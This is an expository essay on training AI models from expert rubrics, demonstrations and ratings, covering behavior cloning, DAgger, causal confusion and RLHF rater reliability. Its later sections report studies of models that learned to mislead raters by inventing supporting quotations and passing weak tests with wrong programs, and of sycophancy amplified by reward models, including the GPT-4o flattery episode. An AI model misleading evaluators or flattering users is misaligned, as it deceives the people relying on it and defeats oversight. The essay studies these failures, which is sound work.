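When a doctor writes a rubric, she says what makes a good reply to a worried son without having any particular reply in mind. Ericsson and Simon distrusted this kind of general question. Some developers have therefore borrowed from cognitive task analysis by asking experts to react to specific outputs.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used by Forum AI, a company that builds AI evaluations. Senior experts look at the same AI answers and explain their verdicts, while interviewers ask which cues mattered and what would have changed their minds. A small team turns the transcripts into written standards and revises them until other experts can apply them consistently. A larger pool of experts then labels a set of answers, and a senior expert settles disputes. Finally, engineers adjust an automated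 judge, without changing the standards, until it reproduces those labels as well as it can.

The company tested this on news answers from chatbots. Two experts who had not written the standards labeled the answers and their cited sources. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.83 on which of six types a source belonged to, 0.69 on whether an outlet was state-controlled, 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, and 0.65 on which way a slanted answer leaned. The last figure is just below the company's minimum of 0.67. The automated judge was compared with the experts' final labels using F1, which combines the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1, and the judge scored 0.81 on source type, 0.97 on state control, 0.86 on neutrality, and 0.79 on political lean.

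These are good figures for judgments about politics, and much better than the three psychiatrists'. But the standards also made the task easier. Deciding whether a source is a newspaper or a think tank takes less judgment than deciding whether an answer used its sources well. When the company compared whole answers, the judge's scores for overall sourcing had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

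Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge with two AI coding agents that had to write their own rubrics. The judge was far better at identifying the sources the experts considered bad, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79, against 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. But the agents had no expert labels to learn from and only one round of revision, and they were scored on categories they had never seen. The comparison shows that a model will not produce a panel's standards on its own, but it can't separate the value of the interviews from that of the labels. The company says it still plans to study what the expert input contributes.

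Forum AI has a commercial interest in the idea that expert judgment is irreplaceable, and its paper gives a generous account of where such judgment can be trusted. It cites Kahneman and Klein's conditions and lists intelligence analysis among the fields where important tasks may meet them, but Shanteau's review placed intelligence analysts among the professions that perform poorly. Some of their tasks may well be learnable, but the paper gives no evidence that its experts ever found out whether they were right. It reports that experts from different backgrounds reason in remarkably similar steps, but Nisbett and Wilson's readers and outsiders also gave very similar explanations, and most of those were wrong.

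### What a rubric gains and loses

A rubric can improve judgment even if it does not describe how the expert thinks. After his interviews in the Israeli army failed to predict anything, Kahneman designed a new one in which interviewers asked recruits factual questions about six traits and scored each trait before going on to the next. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old overall impressions had, though far from perfectly. An overall impression formed only after scoring the traits did about as well as the sum. With the Hodgkin's biopsies, by contrast, only the doctors' separate observations were useful.

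Scoring the parts of a reply separately helps because an overall impression can bias the judgment of each part. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and acted either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating. They insisted that the accent had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the accent irritating. Similarly, a doctor who likes a reply's tone may rate its medical advice too highly. A narrow criterion, such as whether the reply asks about slurred speech, is less open to this bias than a score for "quality". Even so, HealthBench's physicians sometimes disagreed about single criteria.

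In the lens model, a rubric pushes *R*ₛ towards 1 because it applies the same criteria and weights to every reply, but it loses most of *C*, the good judgment that the criteria do not express. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much of the expert's skill is in *C*. Karelaia and Hogarth found more *C* in experts than in novices, so a rubric probably loses the most when a very skilled expert wrote it.

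Suppose our doctor's rubric gives five points for telling the son to seek help today, three for asking about slurred speech or a drooping face, and two for warning that the lack of a fever means little. A two-line reply that does all three gets ten points, and so does an eight-paragraph reply that does all three but mentions the hospital only in the last paragraph. The doctor would much prefer the short reply, because the frightened son may not read to the end of the long one, but she did not think to put that in the rubric. A model trained on the rubric therefore gets no reward for putting the urgent advice first. It may also learn to write longer replies, since each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion.

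Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook the effects of context, of the order in which things appear, and of things that did not happen. Criteria that involve these effects may be more likely to go missing. The doctor may be reacting to something the son left out, such as whether his father still recognizes him. She would notice a dangerous sentence in a reply more easily than a missing question, and the same is probably true when she imagines replies to write a rubric.

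Developers can look for the gaps by showing her pairs of replies that score equally on the rubric and asking which she prefers. If she keeps choosing replies that open with the hospital, they can ask her about those pairs and add a criterion. Sometimes she will keep choosing one kind of reply but give reasons that do not fit her choices. The developers then have no criterion to add, but a model can still learn from her choices without an explanation.

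## Learning from experts' demonstrations

A model can learn from a demonstration even if the expert explains nothing, so demonstrations can help when experts describe their own judgment badly. However, a recording contains only the situations the expert got into, and often leaves out the cues she reacted to. A recording of finished work also leaves out the attempts she threw away.

### The behavior cloning objective

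Suppose our doctor has written *n* answers to worried relatives. Behavior cloning looks for the policy *π* with the lowest loss:

loss(*π*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

The sum covers every word of every answer, and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave to the word she chose, given the question and the answer so far. A word the model gave a 100% chance adds nothing to the loss. A word it gave a 50% chance adds 0.69, and one it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6, so training mostly corrects the model where it gave her words a low probability.

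Nothing in this formula concerns the patient. A word in the expert's greeting counts as much as the word "hospital". The expert doesn't have to be good, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, because the formula measures only resemblance to her. The sum includes only states that she reached herself.

### How small errors compound

Once the model is in use, it continues its own text instead of the doctor's. Suppose it opens with "Confusion in older people can have many causes." She never starts that way, so her answers contain no example of how to get from that sentence to the advice to go to the hospital. The model has to guess, and a bad guess takes it further from anything she wrote.

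Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result for a task of *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1. If the copy errs at a rate of *ε* in the situations the expert reached, then:

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + *T*²*ε*

The square appears because the copy has *T* chances to make its first error, and that error can spoil up to *T* steps. For *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01, the extra cost can reach 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, the maximum for 100 steps. A copy that always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right is 99% accurate on the expert's recordings, but in use its first error may keep it from ever reaching the situations in which it is accurate.

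This is a worst case, and mistakes do less harm in most tasks. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example, in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time and is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. By their formula, it can make about 29 errors in 100 steps when it has to continue from its own predictions.

Their remedy is to have the expert correct the learner's own attempts. The method, called DAgger, first trains a copy on the expert's recordings. The copy then does the task itself, and the expert states what she would have done in each situation it got into. The developers add her answers to the data, train a new copy and repeat. The bound becomes:

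cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + *uTε*

Here *ε* is the error rate in the situations the copy itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *T* = 100, *ε* = 0.01 and *u* = 1, the extra cost is at most 1. If *u* is 10, because an error can take ten steps to repair, the limit rises to 10. If even the expert can't repair the error, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before. For example, a doctor can correct a reply that opens badly, but she can't save the patient once the patient's son has followed advice to wait.

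Ross and colleagues tried both approaches on a racing game whose track floats in space. A person steered, and a simple model learned to copy the steering. Recording more laps did not stop the model from falling off, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, it no longer fell off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., a model trained only on the expert's recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings never showed how to get free.

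### When the expert makes slips

Later theory made cloning look better. Foster and colleagues considered an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a model that can represent her policy exactly. With the logarithmic loss given above, the chance that the model departs from her anywhere in the task shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, however long the task is. A departure can worsen performance by at most *T*, so the gap between the model and the expert grows with *T*, not *T*². The older bound still holds, but it takes the error rate per step as given, and that rate can fall with longer demonstrations because they contain more decisions to learn from. They also proved that, without further assumptions, having the expert correct the model does no better in general.

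In practice, correction often works better. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that this is because real experts make slips. In their model, the expert does what she intends with probability 1 − *η* at each step and otherwise does something random. The learner tries to match what she would achieve without slips. For a task of *T* steps, the number of recordings it needs grows, in the worst case, in proportion to 1/(1 − *η*)^(*T* + 2). With slips at 5% of steps, this factor is about 190 for a task of 100 steps and about 32,000 for one of 200 steps. If the expert instead comments on the learner's attempts, the number of attempts needed grows no faster than *T*², even though her comments contain the same slips.

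An expert's slips do more damage in recorded demonstrations than in comments on a learner's actions, because a slip in a recording changes every situation that follows. If the expert has a 5% chance of slipping at each step, only 0.6% of 100-step recordings would contain no slip (0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006). When the learner acts and the expert comments, a slip spoils only one comment, and the learner continues from its own action. A learner that copies the expert can average away noise in a single decision, but this is much harder in a long task.

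Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea with models as the experts. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its probabilities for each next word of the student's text. One task was to add 31 numbers, keep only the remainder after division by 7, and write out the intermediate steps. With a reliable teacher, most methods worked, and cloning was the fastest. They then used a teacher that made errors at 20% of steps and wrote only random symbols after its first error. The student learned nothing from this teacher through cloning or the standard forms of on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions. With a new version of on-policy distillation, in which the student always writes its most probable next word, it reached perfect accuracy.

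The result gives developers a reason to pay for corrections even when the model could in principle copy the expert perfectly. But the exponential growth is another worst case, and most of the proofs assume that the learner knows how often the expert makes mistakes and what kind. A doctor might also be able to comment on only a few dozen drafts in a day, while a teacher model can comment on a million attempts word by word.

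### Cues missing from the record

A nurse in a neonatal ward notices that a baby smells odd or feels limp, and calls a doctor. The log contains the baby's heart rate, its temperature and the time of the call. A model trained on the log therefore has a record of her call but not of the smell or limpness that prompted it.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example in which doctors always choose treatment A for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, the doctors appear to prefer B but mistakenly choose A a quarter of the time.

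A clone that samples from what it learned will give A to a random quarter of the patients, so it will choose the right treatment only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it will give B to everyone, including every patient with low blood pressure. A low temperature can remove an expert's noise, but in this case it would remove her ability to tell which patients need A.

Benac and colleagues tried to estimate how much information is missing from real intensive care records. A standard method, which infers what clinicians were trying to achieve, matched 63% of their choices in treating low blood pressure. The researchers then added a hidden factor for each patient, kept as small as possible, that would make the clinicians' choices look sensible. The match rose to 89%. In simulations, the factor grew with the amount of information the researchers deliberately hid. But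 they fitted it to the same choices it was meant to explain, so in real records it could also reflect inconsistency and differences between doctors. Treating it as a measure of missing information means assuming that the clinicians were nearly always right.

A model may also learn to rely on the wrong feature. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the light may learn to brake when it is on. This works well on the recordings, where a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model never starts braking. A model that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

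De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier study that used a realistic driving game. A model that received the car's recent path predicted the human driver better than one that did not, but when driving, it covered only about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. Testing models on recordings left out of training can therefore favor the worse driver. In a hospital, an order for a blood culture could mislead a model as the brake light did, because it appears in the chart after someone suspects an infection. A model that learned to raise the alarm based on such orders would score very well on old charts but fail whenever nobody had yet suspected an infection.

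A feature can mislead a learner even if the expert's action did not cause it. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), wind affects both a compass and the expert's steering, so a learner given the compass reading but not the wind may come to rely on the compass. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a condition under which ordinary cloning performs as well as the expert even with hidden causes. The simplest case is a hidden cue that always occurs with a recorded one. Still, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent failures, such as driving models that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and robots that respond to the camera's position and ignore their instructions. Most of these failures have needed separate fixes.

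De Haan and colleagues propose changing a feature and seeing whether the expert's action changes. If somebody switches the brake light on by hand, the driver does not brake. Developers could do the same with the son's message by replacing "since yesterday" with "for the past year", or by adding a fever, and asking the doctor to answer again. Her answers would show which details matter to her without her having to explain them. In simulated tasks, de Haan and colleagues resolved the confusion with far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger needed.

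### Experts who know more than the model

An expert's demonstration can leave out the knowledge behind it. Suppose a doctor's answer cites a figure from a guideline that the model never learned. The model is unlikely to memorize the figure reliably from one answer, but it may well learn that good answers contain precise figures and start to invent them.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this on a small language model. They first asked it questions to find out which claims in a set of example answers it could already recall. They then trained three copies on versions of about 2,000 examples in which the factual claims were all familiar to the model, half familiar, or all unfamiliar. When the copies wrote short biographies, evidence supported 52%, 40% and 39% of their claims respectively, so making half the training claims unfamiliar did about as much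 harm as making all of them unfamiliar.

Much of the gain came because the copy trained on familiar claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 for the copy trained on the mixture. It also made fewer correct claims in total. Its training had made it more cautious about facts it had not learned. A company buying demonstrations may therefore get worse training material from an answer full of impressive detail than from a plainer one, unless the model can look the details up.

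### Finished work and the work behind it

Most expert work that reaches the public has been edited. A legal brief, for example, leaves out the arguments that the lawyer tried and dropped. A model trained on such work learns what a good result looks like, but may learn little about how to produce one.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a math model on 800 correct solutions that the model had written unaided, and another on 800 correct solutions that it had written when given a full solution. The unaided solutions were long and contained many words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". In a sample of harder problems, they averaged about 183 such words each, compared with 9 in the solutions written with help.

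The original model scored 55% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high school competition. It scored 51% after training on unaided solutions, but only 20% after training on solutions written with help. On an easier test, the score fell from 92% to 66%. Every solution in both training sets reached the right answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, attributes the problem to the teacher, which stops hesitating because it already knows the answer, so the student copies its confidence without having the answer.

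The solutions written with help were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison cannot show whether the model needed the expressions of doubt or the discarded steps that came with them. Hesitation is also not always useful. Kim and colleagues note that in chemistry, a related method shortened the model's reasoning while its scores rose, perhaps because the problems were more alike. A person's working notes might also help less than a model's, because people do much of their searching without writing or saying anything.

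Screen recordings and spoken commentary can capture some of that search. A recording would show which parts of a chart the doctor opened and which sentences she deleted, but not what she noticed on the page. If she also thought aloud, she might mention the diagnosis she had considered and dropped. But her commentary would still miss much, as the surgeons' did when they thought aloud while teaching.

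Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose an AI agent that watches a professional at work before it drafts anything, and gains independence one skill at a time. They concede that many different methods could explain the same observed behavior. In their small pilot, which used an existing collection of professional material, average quality scores rose from 0.72 to 0.96 once the agent had structured notes on the professional's method. This is weak evidence, because another model gave the scores, using criteria that came partly from the same process as the notes. Weber and Taneja also warn that recording a coaching session or medical consultation requires a legal basis and respect for the rights of everyone in it. These requirements may explain why finished documents are so much easier to buy than recordings.

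### Choosing what to record

Because professionals can be expert at some parts of their job and not others, a company should choose the tasks before it chooses the people. Our doctor's decisions about who needs care today are worth copying if she has regularly found out what happened to such patients.

The best people to record are those with a history of checked results on the chosen task. When no such history exists, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, estimate skill from the recordings themselves. Their method learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and uses the differences between demonstrators to separate actions into two groups, good and bad. It worked in simulated control tasks even when every demonstrator acted well only 5% to 15% of the time. But the recordings alone cannot show which group is good, so the method needs at least one answer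 from a reliable expert. It also assumes that demonstrators differ only in how often they act well, which would not be true of a cardiologist and a dermatologist, who are good at different things.

Developers can add missing cues to the record. A nurse could note what she saw, smelled and felt when she made the call, before she learns how the case ended. Developers can also restrict the expert to the information the model will have. On the phone, the doctor might hear the father slurring his words in the background and give her advice without asking about his speech. With only the typed message, she would have to ask, and a model needs to learn to ask too. The restriction may make her less accurate, as it did the dermatologists who diagnosed from written lists, so developers would be wise to test her under these conditions before buying a large number of answers.

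Developers have to collect examples of recovery deliberately, because better experts make fewer mistakes and so their ordinary work shows less about repairing them. Developers can have the doctor take over replies that the model has begun badly. Sriraman and colleagues mention another method, DART, which disturbs the expert's actions during the demonstration so that she has to recover, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. Mistakes that experts notice and correct on their own are also worth keeping, as long as the record marks which steps were mistakes. Otherwise, a model trained by cloning will learn to make the mistakes as well as repair them.

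## Learning from experts' ratings

A doctor who rates a model's replies reacts to what the model writes, including openings she would never have used. Her ratings therefore cover situations that her demonstrations leave out. But each rating gives little information, often only which of two replies she preferred, and developers need a formula to turn thousands of these choices into scores.

### From choices to scores

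The 1952 formula behind most reward models is the Bradley-Terry model, named after its two authors. It gives each reply a reward *r* and assumes that:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

How often raters choose A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, raters choose A half the time. They choose A 73% of the time if its reward is 1 point higher, and 88% of the time if it is 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers call this procedure, including the later training on these scores, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

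Suppose the short reply to the worried son is really 2 points better than the long one, so raters prefer it 88% of the time. If tired raters click the wrong reply one time in five, the short one wins 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1 point. The random errors roughly halve the gap, but the better reply still scores higher.

Now suppose nobody misclicks, but every rater finds long replies more thorough and unknowingly adds 3 points for length. The gap becomes 2 − 3 = −1, so the short reply wins only 27% of comparisons and the reward model learns to score the long one higher. Adding a thousand raters with the same habit would only make the estimate of −1 more precise.

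In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the effect of random errors by swapping labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons and training reward models on the altered data. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for chosen and rejected replies. For a larger model, it took 33%. With 10% swapped, the small model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by less than a point. Even with half the labels swapped, which leaves no information, the small model became unsure of everything rather than confidently wrong.

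However, as random errors weakened the signal, the small model's scores followed the length of the replies more closely. The correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were swapped. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons did far more harm than swapping those on the clearest 30%. People probably make mistakes most often on close comparisons, so real errors may do more harm than evenly spread ones.

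### What a rating is

Calling the raters' preference for longer replies a bias assumes that the shorter reply is better. For some questions, which answer is better depends only on what somebody wants. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what they think a rating represents, and distinguishes three possibilities. A rating can be evidence about a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct. It can extend the designers' wishes to cases they have no time to judge themselves. Or it can be an exercise of authority, in which a group of raters decides on behalf of the public.

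Each role requires different raters and different checks. The table divides evidence into two kinds because raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks.

| Role | Whom to choose | Typical question | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' answers | Majority |
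| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | Majority, usually |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know its views | Would most people find this offensive? | Agreement is no test | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to write this? | Agreement is no test | Depends on what is fair |

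The reply to the son involves several of these roles. The urgency of his father's case is a question of fact. The company can largely decide whether the chatbot sounds brisk or warm, since the chatbot is its product. How many needless hospital visits are worth one stroke caught early looks more like a question for the public. A doctor's license makes her a good source on how urgent the case is, but in Coyne's account no single rater has authority over how to weigh needless visits against missed strokes.

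Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition apply directly only when ratings are used as evidence about facts, because they concern how a person learns to predict something that does not depend on her. If a rater's job is to apply the designers' wishes to new cases, the designers can set the criterion themselves and give quick feedback. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. The company answered raters' questions in a chat room and tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Raters can become very good at predicting a company's judgments this way without anyone learning whether the company is right about a subject such as strokes. When ratings are used because the raters have the authority to decide, the main question is whether the group fairly represents the people it decides for.

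A company mixes the roles if it hires doctors for their independent judgment and then drops those who disagree with its own answer key. Doing so discards the evidence it paid for. Coyne also points to vague instructions as a problem. A rater asked to judge whether a reply is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether the company wants her own view, company policy or the community's standards. Some of the disagreement between raters may come from their answering different questions.

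### Grading is a separate skill

A doctor who is good at deciding which patients need care today may be poor at grading a chatbot's answers to that question, even when it has a factual answer. She learned to make the decision by seeing patients, but when grading she has only text. A fluent and precise answer from a colleague is often a sign of knowledge, because people who don't know a subject tend to hesitate, but a language model can write fluently whether or not it is right.

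*Plausibility as Failure*, a 2025 study, describes this problem among people who evaluated model answers over several rounds. According to the study, fluent, well-structured answers led evaluators to fill in gaps and excuse contradictions, and many skimmed for keywords instead of checking the reasoning.

Experts do somewhat better when they know they are looking for errors, but still miss many. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's verdicts on teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the verdicts wrong. The experts clearly rejected 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct verdicts. They were better at catching things wrongly reported (51%) than things wrongly left out (40%). Seeing a planted error had little effect on the experts' own ratings, 21% of which they revised afterward, compared with 17% after seeing a correct verdict.

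Raters also get little of the feedback that would improve their grading. After the doctor picks a reply, she moves on to the next pair without finding out what was wrong with the father or whether his son took him to a hospital. If the company gives her any feedback, it is probably how often she agreed with other raters, which teaches her to agree with them even when they share a mistake.

Some comparisons also require her to predict what the model will be able to do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a longer one away from it. A rater who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the short route. If training on her choice produces a slightly clumsy driver, the car goes over the edge. In an experiment, the researchers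 found that changing people's beliefs about the learner's abilities changed their preferences.

They also calculated how much loss a mistaken belief can cause in a simple case. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by *δ*, the trained system loses at most *δ*/(1 − *γ*) in total, where *γ* is how much each step counts relative to the one before. For *γ* = 0.9, the loss can reach 10*δ*. Our doctor faces a similar choice between a reply that sends the father to hospital and one that keeps him at home with a list of warning signs. The second may be fine if the model always gets the list right, but she can't tell whether it does from one good list.

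### Raters who miss a swap

Wu tested whether raters reliably know which reply they preferred. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot replies. After half of the choices, Wu showed them a new page with a single reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness and first found it in 2005, when people explained why they had chosen faces they had actually rejected. One of Wu's participants chose a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

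The 91% figure overstates how oblivious people were, because a swap counted as detected only if the written reason explicitly mentioned it. In 69 cases, the reason fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, so they still had some memory of the choice. In 42, the reason drew on the reply that had been swapped in. The other 71 reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either reply. By Wu's count, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Language models sorted the reasons, and the results were then checked by hand.

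The participants had made their choices before the swap, so the result also doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong. It casts more doubt on the common safeguard of asking raters for their reasons. If a person can justify either reply, her justification is weak evidence that she chose carefully.

How far this applies to experts is uncertain. The participants judged unfamiliar material and agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many may have had no strong preference to remember. A doctor would probably notice if the page showed that she had told the son to wait until Monday, but she might well miss a swap between two replies that give the same advice in different tones.

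### Ratings without an opinion behind them

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes in two public sets of ratings.

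In the PRISM dataset, people sometimes rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One person typed "Hello", got the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for the same thing in different technical terms.

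These are extreme cases. When people in PRISM rated nearly identical exchanges, about 20% of the pairs of scores were at least 15 points apart. PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. People's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistencies in PRISM where the exchange was identical. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes, as with the greeting, and another 32% to preferences that people had formed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another. The researchers had to infer these causes from the content. The percentages also describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show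 how common non-attitudes are.

PluriHarms reports that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The study measured consistency by dividing the variance of each person's scores on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of the same person's scores. It then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted the request as harmful if most of their scores were above 50.

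Compared with verdicts from all raters, 17 changed when the five raters came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure may combine both comparisons, as 28 changes among 150 requests. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

More seriously, the measure can penalize good judgment. Suppose a rater gives a low harm score to a question about how to keep a teenager safe from self-harm and a high one to a request for methods. Her scores on the theme vary widely, so she looks less consistent than a rater who calls everything on the subject harmful. This may partly explain why the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average. The study shows that verdicts from five raters depend heavily on which raters a company keeps, but not that the filtered verdicts were better. Ghafouri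 and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Both studies used ordinary people, and experts probably have firmer opinions within their field. But companies also ask experts to score qualities like warmth or engagement, and a cardiologist's opinions about those may be no firmer than anyone else's.

### How training wears out a cue

So far, the replies have stayed the same while people judged them. In RLHF, the ratings change the replies, which can make previously reliable cues unreliable.

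Suppose our doctor has noticed that replies that name a clinical guideline tend to be good. Before training, 60% of good replies name one, compared with 20% of bad replies. If half of all replies are good, a reply that names a guideline is good 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the time. The doctor tends to choose such replies, so the reward model scores them highly, and the language model learns to name a guideline in 95% of its replies, good or bad. A reply that names one is now good only 50% of the time. The doctor's intuition was right when she formed it, but she can't tell from what she sees on the screen that it has stopped working.

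The rater's environment is then wicked, because her experience no longer matches the replies she has to judge. The developers may not notice either, because her ratings go up. This is most likely with cues that are easy to fake. A program that runs correctly on difficult inputs is a safer cue, because a model can hardly write one without solving most of the problem.

The best-known experiment on this is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

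After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but hardly more of it was correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of its answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting quotations. The programs were still wrong and were harder to read, but they passed the simple tests that raters tended to write.

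In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the set-up. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained received stories cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When the researchers supplied the full text and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

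They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human judges. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as its reward rose. The original result is therefore weak evidence about how often normal training misleads people, but it is still a useful example of training with no valid cues. A reward model without access to the story can reward only how convincing an argument sounds, so that is all the language model can improve. With access to the story, answering correctly became a good way for the language model to earn reward.

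In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) provide newer evidence about one cue, agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models then scored the replies. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

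In the ideal case they analyze, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's reward and *β* is how hard the developers push for reward, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If agreeing and correcting replies are equally common at first and agreeing ones score 1 point higher, the share of agreeing replies rises from 50% to 73% for *β* = 1 and to 95% for *β* = 3. If the model almost never agrees with the error at first, the share rises by far fewer percentage points.

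To check the direction of the effect, the researchers had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user's error more often on questions where the reward was higher for agreement, and less often on the rest. Stronger optimization is therefore harmful only where the reward is higher for agreeing with an error, which was true of a minority of these questions.

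A similar problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which millions of people were using. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days.

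Before the release, the standard tests looked good and users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they had not named flattery as the problem, and OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback instead. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers had spent a lot of time with earlier models, so their unease may have been a skilled intuition of the kind Klein describes. One case can't establish that, though, since OpenAI doesn't report how often such hunches are wrong.

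### Time, tools and practice for raters

Defenders of ratings can still point out that judging work is usually easier than doing it, at least when a rater can check what matters. For example, she can easily find a wrong quotation if she has the source and time to look.

More time clearly helps. In the story experiment, the correct answers came from three to five readers per question, who had no time limit. The hurried raters had three minutes for a story of several thousand words. People could therefore judge the answers, but paying several of them to read without a time limit for every rating would be expensive.

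Tools help less if raters use them only for easy checks. The programming students could run the code and earned more for correct verdicts, yet their error rate rose from 31% to 46% after the model's training. In a pilot study, raters wrote only about 2.4 tests per program, mostly with simple inputs. A tool that suggested unusual inputs might have helped them more than being able to run the code did.

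Developers could also replace the raters with language models, which don't get tired. But models respond to misleading cues of their own. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model revised flawed texts with and without a user's comments. Model judges consistently preferred the revisions made without comments, even though these fixed the flaw less often. Wu found that models also change their judgments under pressure. When told that the other reply was much better and asked to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

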